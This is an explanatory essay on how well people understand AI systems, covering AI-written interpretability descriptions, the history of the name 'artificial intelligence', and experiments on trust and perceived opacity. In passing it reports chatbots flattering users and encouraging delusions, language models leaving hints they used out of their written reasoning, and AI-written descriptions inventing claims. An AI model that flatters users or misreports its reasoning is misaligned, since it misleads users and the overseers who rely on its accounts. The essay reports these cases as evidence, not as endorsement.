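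One response is to have AI systems write the explanations as well. Researchers already depend on this, since nobody could describe hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand. But these explanations can be wrong. One description produced by Anthropic's natural language autoencoders included the false claim that the text contained phrases like "Wearing my white jacket". A person can catch this kind of error by reading the text, but an invented claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch because there is no original to compare it with. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

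Computation also limits the method, which generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes. At 300 tokens each, descriptions for every token of a 10,000-token conversation would total 3 million tokens, or more than twenty long books. Someone would then need another AI system to summarise them.

Whether AI-written explanations help people understand a model depends on what people can do with them. If a researcher reads an AI-written description of a circuit and uses it to correctly predict what will happen when they change an activation, they understand that part of the model as well as if they had written the description themselves. If they can only repeat the description, they are trusting the AI as they would trust an expert. If AI systems write the explanation, choose the tests and judge the results, people receive only the conclusion.

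*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) makes a similar argument about science in general. When people stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding it required usually passed to other people, such as specialists and toolmakers, and people still judged the results. AI can take over the whole research cycle, including the criticism that would normally expose mistakes, so that no human understands the work. The paper contrasts this with an earlier mathematical proof in which a computer checked the cases. People accepted it partly because humans had designed its strategy and could understand the program.

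Few people will do this checking themselves. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) describes law and science as slow, costly institutions to which modern states give special authority over facts, and gives this as the reason language models have caused controversy in courts and universities. Auditors of AI systems are in a similar position. Other people rely on their findings, which are worth less if the auditors have merely passed on another model's output.

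An auditor could pick 300 AI-written descriptions at random from 300,000, derive a prediction from each, and test it by changing the model's activations. If all 300 predictions held, the auditor could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of the descriptions would fail the same test. That could still leave up to 3,000 faulty descriptions, and if only one description concealed something dangerous, the sample would probably miss it.

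## What the word “artificial” leads people to expect

People do not always understand what they make, and auditors have to test explanations of AI systems even though people built them. The name "artificial intelligence" may encourage people to expect that a system's makers can explain it, because "artificial" can mean "made by people", though the word has other meanings.

### Light, flowers and smiles

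Artificial light is real light that comes from a lamp instead of the sun. An artificial flower looks like a flower but is made of silk or plastic. An artificial smile is insincere. The word can mean that something is made by people, that it imitates something else, or that it is not genuine. Herbert Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, cites a dictionary that gives "manufactured" as a synonym, but also "sham", "spurious" and "trumped up". Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, thought such definitions reflected people's deep distrust of their own products. He asked readers to take the word neutrally, as meaning "man-made".

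He adds that people would use "artificial" for a gem made of coloured glass that resembles sapphire, but "synthetic" for a man-made stone with the same chemistry as sapphire. The philosopher John Haugeland drew the same distinction with diamonds in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). Haugeland thought "synthetic intelligence" was a better name for what AI researchers wanted to build, which was real intelligence made by people.

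Whether something counts as an imitation can depend on how one describes it. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport points out in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022) that a program that composes in the style of Bach really does write music, whether good or bad. Its output could be described as both real music and imitation Bach.

"Artificial" can also mean "not genuine," and this meaning may affect what people expect, because the person behind a fake usually knows how it works. Wolfgang von Kempelen knew why his chess-playing machine of 1770, the Mechanical Turk, played so well, because he had built it to hide a human player. People who think of AI as a kind of trick may likewise assume that somebody at the company knows how it works. But an imitation can be as hard to understand as the real thing, so the word does not tell us whether anyone understands the program.

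### How the field got its name

The name dates from 1955, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer research project on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. Their proposal, which Rapaport quotes, rests on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". Under this plan, the makers would have understood intelligence first and then built the machine from their description. The field has kept the name, but developers now build language models without such a description.

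McCarthy later gave modest reasons for the name. "I had to call it something," he said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), adding that he vaguely felt he had heard the phrase before but had never been able to trace it. When his interviewer spoke of using computers to "imitate" intelligence, McCarthy objected to the verb because he wanted to make computers *be* intelligent. He thought it irrelevant whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism did the work. He evidently meant "artificial" as in artificial light, although his own proposal had used the word "simulate".

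McCarthy also had a tactical reason for choosing the name. In a book review quoted in SysCoI's *John McCarthy and the ‘AI’ schism from ‘cybernetics’* (2024), he wrote that he wanted to escape association with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. He thought its emphasis on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having to either accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him. According to Mishra's *What’s in a name?* (2024), McCarthy feared that Wiener, who was possessive about his ideas and had already clashed with Shannon, might dominate a meeting on "cybernetics". None of these reasons concerned how well people would understand the machines.

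Simon said he was not responsible for the phrase "artificial intelligence". His group had preferred "complex information processing" and "simulation of cognitive processes", but he found "simulate" no better, since its dictionary definition included "counterfeit" and "pretend". He concluded that it might be easier to rid "artificial intelligence" of these associations than to stop using the phrase.

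### Do people understand what they make?

The word "artificial" invites an argument with two premises:

1. People make AI systems.
2. People understand what they make.
3. So somebody understands AI systems.

Someone who accepts this argument will probably suspect developers who deny understanding their models of hiding something or of showing off.

The Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico gave the best-known defence of the second premise. In *On the Most Ancient Wisdom of the Italians* (1710), he argued that the true and the made are interchangeable. He held that knowing something fully means knowing how to put it together from its elements, which only its maker knows. Geometers can prove theorems because they construct the figures, but only God, who made nature, fully knows it. In his later *New Science*, Vico extended the argument to society, claiming that people can discover its principles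 because they made it.

Vico's principle implies only that developers know the training program, not the finished model, because they put together the program but not the weights. He also did not think that people understand their institutions while they are creating them. Near the end of *New Science*, he describes people who pursue narrow, selfish aims and end up founding families and cities they never planned. If AI is like this, people may come to understand it through study, but its makers do not necessarily understand it now.

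The philosopher Amie Thomasson defends a narrower kind of authority in *Realism and Human Kinds* (2003). Biologists could discover that everyone had been badly wrong about what whales are, but the makers of corkscrews cannot all be badly wrong about what corkscrews are, because a person makes a corkscrew only by having a largely correct idea of one and largely carrying it out. This authority concerns what sort of thing an artefact is, not everything about how it works. OpenAI's engineers could hardly have been wrong that they had made a chatbot, but they were wrong about whether its April 2025 version would flatter people.

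The second premise fails for some familiar products. Bakers made leavened bread for thousands of years, and knew that a lump of old dough would make new dough rise, before Louis Pasteur showed in the late 1850s that living yeast causes fermentation. Simon counts cattle as artefacts too, since people bred them for their own purposes. Breeders of Belgian Blue cattle spent decades selecting animals with unusually heavy muscles before geneticists found in 1997 that the cause was a fault in a gene that normally limits muscle growth. The calves are also often so large that vets have to deliver them by Caesarean section, which the breeders had not wanted.

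Markets are a harder case because nobody makes them the way a baker makes bread. Each trader understands their own order, and an exchange writes its own rules. At one point on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares was down about 9 per cent for the day, but it regained most of the loss within half an hour. Regulators had the rules and the order records, yet they took almost five months to publish an explanation, which others then disputed.

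A defender of the premise could reply that the baker only sets up conditions in which yeast makes the bread rise, and that people understand what they make in the full sense of designing each part. This makes the second premise more plausible but the first one false, because developers did not design the parts of a trained network. That is why such systems are described as "grown, not built". The argument seems to work only if "make" has a loose meaning in the first premise and a strict one in the second.

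Even the strict version has exceptions. The engineers who built early time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once, had designed the hardware and written the software themselves. But Simon reports that most of their designs had serious deficiencies at first, and that most predictions of performance were "startlingly inaccurate". The engineers had to build the systems and watch how they behaved. Simon accepts that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, but he points out that people who know all the premises may still not know what follows from them.

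In all these cases, the makers know what they wanted and what they did to get it, but they don't always know the mechanism that produced the result. Bakers could explain why they kept old dough, and breeders could explain why they chose one bull over another. AI developers can answer questions about their choice of data and rewards, and "nobody understands it" is no excuse for refusing. But it is harder to predict a model's behaviour from its purpose than a corkscrew's, because people use the same chatbot to write poems, check contracts and fix software.

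### What experiments on names have found

Experiments can test whether the word "artificial" actually leads people to reason this way. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports the most relevant ones, which tested how the name of a decision-making system affects what people think of it.

In their first experiment, 397 English-speaking adults, most of them in Britain, each saw one of ten names for a system and rated the system with no other information about it. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. "Complex" combines three statements, two of which are about how easy the system is to understand, so it comes close to measuring perceived opacity.

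| Name | Complex | Controllable | Humanlike | Competent | Familiar | Tangible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.39 | 4.01 | 2.98 | 2.89 |
| Algorithm | 3.66 | 3.69 | 1.97 | 3.74 | 3.26 | 2.41 |
| Automated system | 3.19 | 3.64 | 1.82 | 3.71 | 3.46 | 2.65 |
| Computer | 3.25 | 4.22 | 1.65 | 4.23 | 4.34 | 4.19 |
| Computer program | 3.51 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 4.10 | 3.80 | 2.91 |
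| Decision support system | 3.24 | 3.37 | 2.33 | 3.45 | 2.55 | 2.05 |
| Machine learning | 3.79 | 3.38 | 2.09 | 3.69 | 2.79 | 2.15 |
| Robot | 3.82 | 3.93 | 1.90 | 3.85 | 2.54 | 3.46 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.68 | 3.43 | 1.93 | 3.44 | 2.29 | 2.43 |
| Technical system | 3.60 | 3.78 | 1.74 | 3.88 | 3.54 | 2.50 |

The name affected all six ratings, accounting for 44 per cent of the variation in familiarity but only 11 per cent in complexity. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than every other name except "decision support system", though its average was below the midpoint of the scale. They rated it as significantly more complex than a computer, an automated system or a decision support system, but not significantly more complex than an algorithm, a robot or machine learning. Any reassurance the word "artificial" gives people that they could understand the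 system was too weak to show up in these ratings. But nobody asked them whether the system's makers understood it, and a person could easily think that engineers understand AI even if laypeople can't.

The same participants judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Their judgements varied greatly by task but not significantly by the system's name. Langer and colleagues suggest that comparing a system with a human may lead people to think of it as "not a human", whatever its name.

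The second experiment had 622 participants and used six of the names, plus a human manager for comparison. Each person read about a decision that affected an employee. In one version the system assigned him a machine part to check in a factory, and in the other it evaluated his call-centre work from recordings of his calls. Participants rated trust and fairness from 1 to 7.

| Who or what decides | Trust, evaluating work | Fairness, evaluating work | Trust, assigning work | Fairness, assigning work |
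|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.80 | 5.38 | 5.96 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 3.00 | 4.94 | 5.62 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 3.74 | 4.73 | 5.73 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 3.41 | 4.86 | 5.89 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 3.15 | 5.28 | 5.91 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 3.38 | 5.14 | 5.67 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.05 | 4.60 | 5.56 |

When the system evaluated Chris's work, people trusted "artificial intelligence" least and a "sophisticated statistical model" most, with a gap of about one standard deviation. They also trusted an "algorithm" and a "robot" significantly more than "artificial intelligence", and rated the "algorithm" significantly fairer than "artificial intelligence". When the system assigned work, the order was quite different, and the statistical model came last. A third measure, seven questions about whether the procedure was just, showed no effect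 of the name.

The result for the statistical model is statistically strong, but part of it may come from the flattering word "sophisticated". The results for "algorithm" and "robot" only just reach the usual threshold for significance, and comparing five names on three measures would be expected to produce nearly one such result by chance even if names made no difference. The task mattered more than any name, since trust in "artificial intelligence" rose from 2.48 to 4.94 when the system assigned work instead of evaluating it.

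A later experiment changed the description of a system instead of its name. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented eight pairs of products, such as two health apps, and wrote a humanlike and a plain description of each. The humanlike versions described the product as a thinker, an agent, a living thing or a speaker. Each of the 954 participants saw a humanlike description of one product in every pair and a plain description of the other. They answered one or both of two questions: which product they would trust more for their own use, and which would give its users better output.

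Overall, participants were no more likely to choose the products with humanlike descriptions. In the first of the two studies, however, they chose the products described as thinkers 56.5 per cent of the time when asked about personal trust. That share varied from 54 to 64 per cent between products, and Inie and colleagues conclude that the kind of product, combined with the kind of language, matters more than humanlike language in general.

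*From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors the public uses for AI, reports that people who think of AI as a "friend" or "assistant" trust it more. But these people chose their own metaphors, so they may have called AI a friend because they already trusted it. The finding therefore may not conflict with the previous point.

None of these studies separates the effect of "artificial" from that of "intelligence". Langer and colleagues always presented the two words together, and Inie and colleagues did not vary either word systematically. "Intelligence" alone could explain why "artificial intelligence" seemed comparatively humanlike. Any effect of "artificial" by itself is therefore conjecture, including my suggestion that it encourages people to think somebody must understand these systems.

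Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by describing the same chatbot to different groups as "artificial intelligence", "synthetic intelligence", "machine intelligence" or just "an intelligent system", and asking whether anyone fully understands how it works. They would need larger groups than Langer and colleagues, whose first experiment had about 40 people per name. Each group needs roughly 16/d² people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups. The first experiment could therefore reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.25 would require about 256 people per group.

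There is also some reason to doubt that people have the first premise in mind. Emily Tucker's *Artifice and Intelligence* (2022) cites interviews by the FrameWorks Institute, a research organisation, in which people stressed that an algorithm needs good data but did not seem to recognise that the algorithm itself was constructed. Some thought of algorithmic prediction as a kind of divination. Such people would not conclude that a system's makers understand it, because they are not thinking about makers.

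### Other names

Tucker directs Georgetown's Center on Privacy and Technology, which announced in March 2022 that it would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Its staff would instead say as specifically as possible what a technology is and how it works, name the company behind it, and attribute actions to people. They might write "machine training" because "machine learning" sounds like something a computer does by itself. If secrecy kept them from understanding a product, they would say so. One of Tucker's examples is software that labels workers' emotions using a method its makers treat as a trade secret.

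This policy makes it much harder to forget that people build and sell these systems, but it may strengthen the expectation that somebody understands them. A reader who learns that a company is keeping its method secret will naturally assume that the company knows how its system works. With a large language model, the company knows how it trained the model but mostly doesn't know how the resulting model works. The center could avoid this misunderstanding by also saying when the company itself does not know. Technical names carry another risk. In Langer's second experiment, people were more willing to have an employee judged by a "sophisticated statistical model" than by an "artificial intelligence", although they knew nothing else about either.

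Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. She also co-authored Inie's paper, which uses "probabilistic automation" instead. "Probabilistic" might help prepare people for errors, but "automation" suggests a machine carrying out a known procedure, which would again lead them to expect that someone could write the procedure down. Haugeland's "synthetic" has a similar drawback, because a chemist who synthesises sapphire knows what it consists of. It also implies an answer to whether the intelligence is real.

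The historian Yuval Noah Harari suggests in *Nexus* (2024) that we read "AI" as "alien intelligence", because these systems depend less and less on human designs. Unlike "artificial", "alien" would prepare people for strange mistakes and would not lead them to assume that an engineer could explain every answer. But it could also make people think that nobody can ever understand the systems and that no company is responsible for them. The comparison is also imperfect, because language models learn largely from text that people wrote, and researchers can read and change every number inside them.

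"Grown" more accurately conveys what developers do and don't know, since most people accept that a gardener can be responsible for a plant without knowing how its cells work. But it is still a biological metaphor, one of the kinds of humanlike language that Inie and colleagues tested, and it might suggest that a model has needs or a natural course of development. The word also doesn't always imply ignorance, since manufacturers grow diamonds in laboratories and chemists understand those diamonds very well.

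Changing the name may make little difference. Simon predicted that "artificial intelligence" would become an ordinary idiom, and most people now just say "AI". They may no longer notice the word "artificial", much as few people who say "atom" think of the Greek for "indivisible". People would still expect engineers to understand the AI systems they make, because engineers usually understand the bridges and cars they build.

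## How people judge what they and others understand about AI

The expectation that engineers understand the AI they build is an example of perceived opacity, which is a person's belief about how well people can understand a system, whether or not that belief is right. The belief may be about oneself ("I don't know how this works") or about everyone ("nobody knows how this works"). A person can hold the first belief without the second. Most people who can't explain how a lock works, for example, have no doubt that a locksmith can.

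Believing that AI systems are opaque is different from distrusting the companies that make them, though the two are easily confused. In a CNN poll that Good Morning America reported in 2026, 69 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies only "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. Many of them may believe that the companies know exactly how their chatbots work, since a company that understands its product can rig it. Lack of interest is also different from perceived opacity. Someone who has never wondered how a chatbot works may tick "neither agree nor disagree" in a survey without having any view on whether it can be explained.

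### What surveys have asked

Many people believe chatbots work in a way that would be easy to understand. In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked US adults what a tool like ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. Forty-five per cent thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 per cent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. If each person could choose only one answer, at most 34 per cent chose the right one. Some of the 45 per cent may have been thinking of web search, but even then the model composes its reply one token at a time.

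If chatbots worked from a database, somebody could look up the entry behind a wrong answer and correct it. People who believe chatbots work this way underestimate how opaque they are. Given that belief, they also have good reason to be suspicious of a company that says it can't explain an answer.

In October 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison put more detailed statements to 2,519 US adults in a nationally representative web survey. The table gives some results, in per cent, from *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). Sampling error is about two percentage points either way.

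| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI systems are transparent about how they produce content | 24.5 | 29.2 | 46.3 |
| They can only do what humans tell them to do | 41.5 | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| They should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions | 65.3 | 23.5 | 11.3 |
| Even when an AI gives a definitive answer, it might still be wrong | 74.4 | 20.5 | 5.1 |
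| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell you the truth | 18.0 | 31.1 | 50.9 |

Most people evidently know that chatbots make mistakes. Their views on opacity are less clear. Someone might say generative AI isn't transparent because companies keep secrets, because chatbots often give no sources, or because nobody can trace an answer to its causes. The second statement is also ambiguous. Nobody at OpenAI told GPT-4o to encourage people's delusions, but the company's engineers chose the rewards that probably led to this. Some people who agreed with the third statement may have meant that the companies should be responsible.

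Before answering these questions, respondents read that generative AI creates new content by learning patterns from existing data. This contradicts the database view, so their answers may be better informed than those of people who had not read it.

Eom and colleagues did not ask whether developers understand their own systems. A useful survey question would ask whether a company knows why its chatbot gave a particular answer, knows but keeps it secret, doesn't know but could find out, or could never find out. The answers would matter for policy, since someone who chose "keeps it secret" would probably want a disclosure law.

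Interviews in India and the United States suggest that not knowing how something works need not make people dislike or distrust it. *Where Information Comes From*, from CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology, reports that interviewees lacked deep knowledge of how either journalists or chatbots produce their content. They were generally negative about the news media but positive about chatbots, and when a chatbot got something wrong, they patiently corrected it and carried on. Interviews can't show how common this attitude is.

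### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also misjudge how much they themselves understand. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called one such error the illusion of explanatory depth. In their procedure, as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) likewise reports that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than their understanding of mechanisms.

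One reason may be that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker. They want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. Chatbots probably encourage this confusion, because anyone who can type can use one. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

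*The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) tested whether the illusion is stronger for human decisions than for algorithmic ones. Each of its three experiments had about 400 participants, recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Participants read about either a person or an algorithm judging whether a prisoner would reoffend, how well a job applicant did in a video interview, or whether a scan showed arthritis. Half of them rated their understanding of the process from 1 to 7 straight away, and the other half had to explain the process in detail first.

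| Who or what decides | Understanding, rated straight away | Understanding, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing prisoners | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who did not first have to explain anything rated their understanding of the judge 1.39 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. Among those who had tried to explain, the gap was only 0.19 points. The gap also shrank for the radiologist and the recruiter, though people who had tried to explain still rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.80 points higher than that of the algorithm.

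Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person does much the same. To test this, they told some of 400 participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether someone will reoffend, and told the rest that people find it very difficult. After trying to explain how the judge decides, participants who heard it was easy lowered their rating of how well they understood the judge by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 for those who heard it was difficult. What participants heard made no significant difference to how far ratings fell for the algorithm. In another experiment, people who first described how they differed from a radiologist also overestimated their understanding less.

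The experiments measured how much people felt they understood, so a fall in their ratings doesn't prove that they had understood nothing. The instructions told participants to write "GAP" wherever they could not explain something, which would draw anyone's attention to what they didn't know. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding, so part of the fall may be a general loss of confidence. That would not by itself explain why ratings fell further for humans than for algorithms, although ratings for algorithms started lower and had less room to fall.

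People's confidence about judges may also be partly justified. People can often predict what someone else will do by imagining what they would do themselves, even if they can't explain how that person decides. Researchers could check this by asking people to predict how a judge and an algorithm would decide new cases.

### What explanations do to confidence

*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) reports a similar illusion about medical decisions in five experiments with 2,699 people. Participants believed they understood doctors better than they understood algorithms, which made them less willing to use the algorithms. Brief explanations of how an algorithm decides made people more willing to use it.

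A poster by Cadario (2020), based on an earlier version of the research, gives figures for two of the experiments, both on detecting skin cancer. In one, people who saw no explanation rated their willingness to use the service at 5.18 out of 7 if a doctor made the diagnosis and 4.61 if an algorithm did. Among people who saw a simple visual explanation, the ratings were 5.32 and 5.31, so the gap nearly disappeared. In the other experiment, the gap was 1.08 without an explanation and 0.58 with one.

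The researchers also ran two Google advertisements for a skin cancer app. The first described an algorithm that checks whether moles are cancerous, and the second described one that checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour. People clicked on the second, more detailed advertisement 6.36 per cent of the time and on the first 3.29 per cent of the time, over 14,013 viewings in all. But clicking on an advertisement doesn't mean deciding to rely on the app, and Google may have shown the two advertisements to different kinds of people.

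One of the visual explanations showed an algorithm comparing a photograph with a library of harmless and cancerous moles. A patient can easily follow this, but learns little from it about when the app will fail. If the app uses a neural network, the explanation is probably also unfaithful, because such a network normally does not search a library when it examines a new photograph. An explanation can therefore make people feel that they understand an algorithm, and make them more willing to use it, without making them much better at judging whether it is right. Even the prospect of an explanation can foster an illusion of understanding, according to *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* by Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak.

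In the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people who could see inside a simple model were better at predicting its output. But they were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Chatbots give explanations in ordinary language, and people tend to find long ones convincing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. Each person judged answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions, based on the model's explanations. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities, normally hidden from users, that it gave to possible answers.

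In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. The figure for people's confidence was only 59 or 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The model's activations therefore contained useful information about its reliability that was missing from its explanations.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Some answers came with no reasons, only a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the same measure, people scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

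These models are old, and the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely. GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent of its set right, so someone who judged chatbots accurately in general would have been overconfident on this set. But that does not explain why people could barely tell which answers were right, or why extra words made them more confident.

### Why people who know less may want more AI

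The experiments on judges and doctors measured how well people *felt* they understood something. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) used multiple-choice questions to test what people knew about AI. In six studies with between 234 and 1,099 participants, those who knew less were generally more willing to use AI. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurer which customers they would target with AI products, all of them chose those who knew more about AI.

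One study tested 234 undergraduates' knowledge of AI with 25 questions, then asked how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a scale from 1 (not using it at all) to 5 (submitting its work unchanged). Students' ratings were on average 0.05 points lower for each additional question they got right, or about half a point lower for ten. Knowledge accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation between students, and about half of 1 per cent in a later study of 1,000 people, so it is of little use for predicting how willing any one person is to use AI.

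Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries using an Ipsos survey from late 2021, and found that people in countries with less AI expertise viewed AI more favourably. This is weaker evidence about how individuals think. The measure of expertise included the number of people with AI jobs, and one of the four survey questions asked whether AI would profoundly change daily life, which people could agree with even if they dreaded the change. The pattern held for each question separately, and it was weaker but still present after the researchers adjusted for countries' income, education and life expectancy.

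The researchers' explanation is that people who know less about AI are more likely to find it magical and feel awe when it does something that seems to need human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny. They felt this way even though they thought AI less capable, and feared it more, than better-informed people did. When the task did not seem to need distinctly human qualities, the pattern reversed, and people who knew more were keener to use AI.

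This may explain why the result differs from that of the skin cancer experiments, where explanations made people more willing to use an algorithm. Comparing moles by shape and colour does not seem to require distinctly human qualities, so there is little sense of magic for an explanation to remove. The skin cancer experiments also raised people's sense of understanding directly, whereas Tully and colleagues only measured existing differences in knowledge, so something else about well-informed people may account for their reluctance. In one study, however, the pattern held after the researchers controlled for general knowledge, desire for autonomy and readiness to adopt new technology.

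### Is AI held to a double standard?

If people understand human decisions less well than they think, they may be demanding too much of AI. In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. He was sentenced to six years, partly because an algorithm rated him likely to reoffend, and he appealed because the algorithm's method was a trade secret. Bonezzi and colleagues cite the case and point out that nobody can observe how a judge reaches a decision either. John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that we should not ask more of algorithms than of people. When we ask a judge to explain a decision, we expect her to give her reasons without describing what her neurons did.

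People can also give unfaithful reasons for their choices. In a study reported in 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. Language models do something similar when they use a hint but leave it out of their written reasoning.

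Bonezzi and colleagues argue that holding accurate but inexplicable algorithms to stricter standards than less accurate people may harm society. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, replied that someone must first show that the algorithms are more accurate in hiring, health care or sentencing. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* adds that preferring accurate black boxes to less accurate but more interpretable systems may harm patients. For example, a system that did well in trials might become unreliable when a hospital buys a new scanner, and doctors who don't know what the system relies on might not notice.

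The strongest reason for treating people and algorithms differently is that society has never depended only on understanding how judges decide. People have long experience of how others go wrong, through prejudice, tiredness or bribery, and have built institutions to deal with it. American federal judges must state their reasons for a sentence in open court, and a higher court can overturn it. An employer can dismiss a recruiter who discriminates. Comparable arrangements for AI are new and mostly untested. A widely used model can also repeat the same mistake in thousands of courtrooms, while a judge's prejudice affects the cases in one.

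One great advantage of algorithms is that, as with the clinic's chatbot, a developer can rerun a case with a single detail changed, such as the defendant's postcode, which nobody can do with a judge. It therefore seems reasonable to ask judges for reasons and the possibility of appeal, and to ask companies that sell algorithms for experiments like this one. This standard would not excuse the secrecy in the Loomis case, because outsiders can't run or check such experiments properly if the company refuses them access.

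The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) object to automated decisions for reasons other than opacity. They argue that machines cannot yet take account of emotion, morality or values, and that automation shifts attention towards whatever people can count. These objections would apply even to a simple scoring formula that everyone understood.

### Would it help to tell people that nobody understands AI?

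When developers say that nobody fully understands their models, perhaps to make users more careful, the warning can lower people's trust without making it more accurate. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and a user rates their confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. The error for each answer is the squared difference between that rating and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong. The average error over all the answers measures how accurate the user's trust is, and lower is better.

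| User's confidence | Error |
|---|---|
| 90% in every answer | 0.25 |
| 70% in every answer | 0.21 |
| 50% in every answer | 0.25 |
| 80% in right answers, 40% in wrong ones | 0.08 |

If an AI system's answers are right 70 per cent of the time, a warning that lowers a user's confidence in each answer from 90 to 50 per cent leaves the mean squared error of their predictions unchanged. Lowering it to 70 per cent reduces the error a little. Users improve far more by learning to tell which answers are likely to be right, and a general statement about AI can't teach them that.

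Steyvers and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence, although the researchers had added them regardless of whether the model was unsure. The researchers then reanalyzed their results using only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve people's own answers to the questions, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

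Telling people that nobody understands AI, like adding "I am not sure" to every answer, probably doesn't help them judge which answers to trust. It might not even lower their trust. The skin cancer experiments suggest that people avoid algorithms they feel they don't understand, but Tully and colleagues' results suggest that AI could be more attractive to some people when it seems mysterious. None of these experiments directly tested how people react to being told that nobody understands AI.

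Researchers could do so by giving three groups the task that Steyvers and colleagues used. One group would get no extra information, another would read that experts do not understand how the model works, and the third would see how often the model had been right on each subject. The third group would probably do best because, as Kandul (2023) points out, people can use an AI's past accuracy to predict its performance.

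The statement is more useful to people deciding whether to allow a system at all. A regulator considering chatbots for courts can look at their record on past cases, but also needs to know that nobody can explain most of their individual answers. If a chatbot gets an unusual case wrong, the court may be unable to find out why, or which earlier decisions had the same fault.
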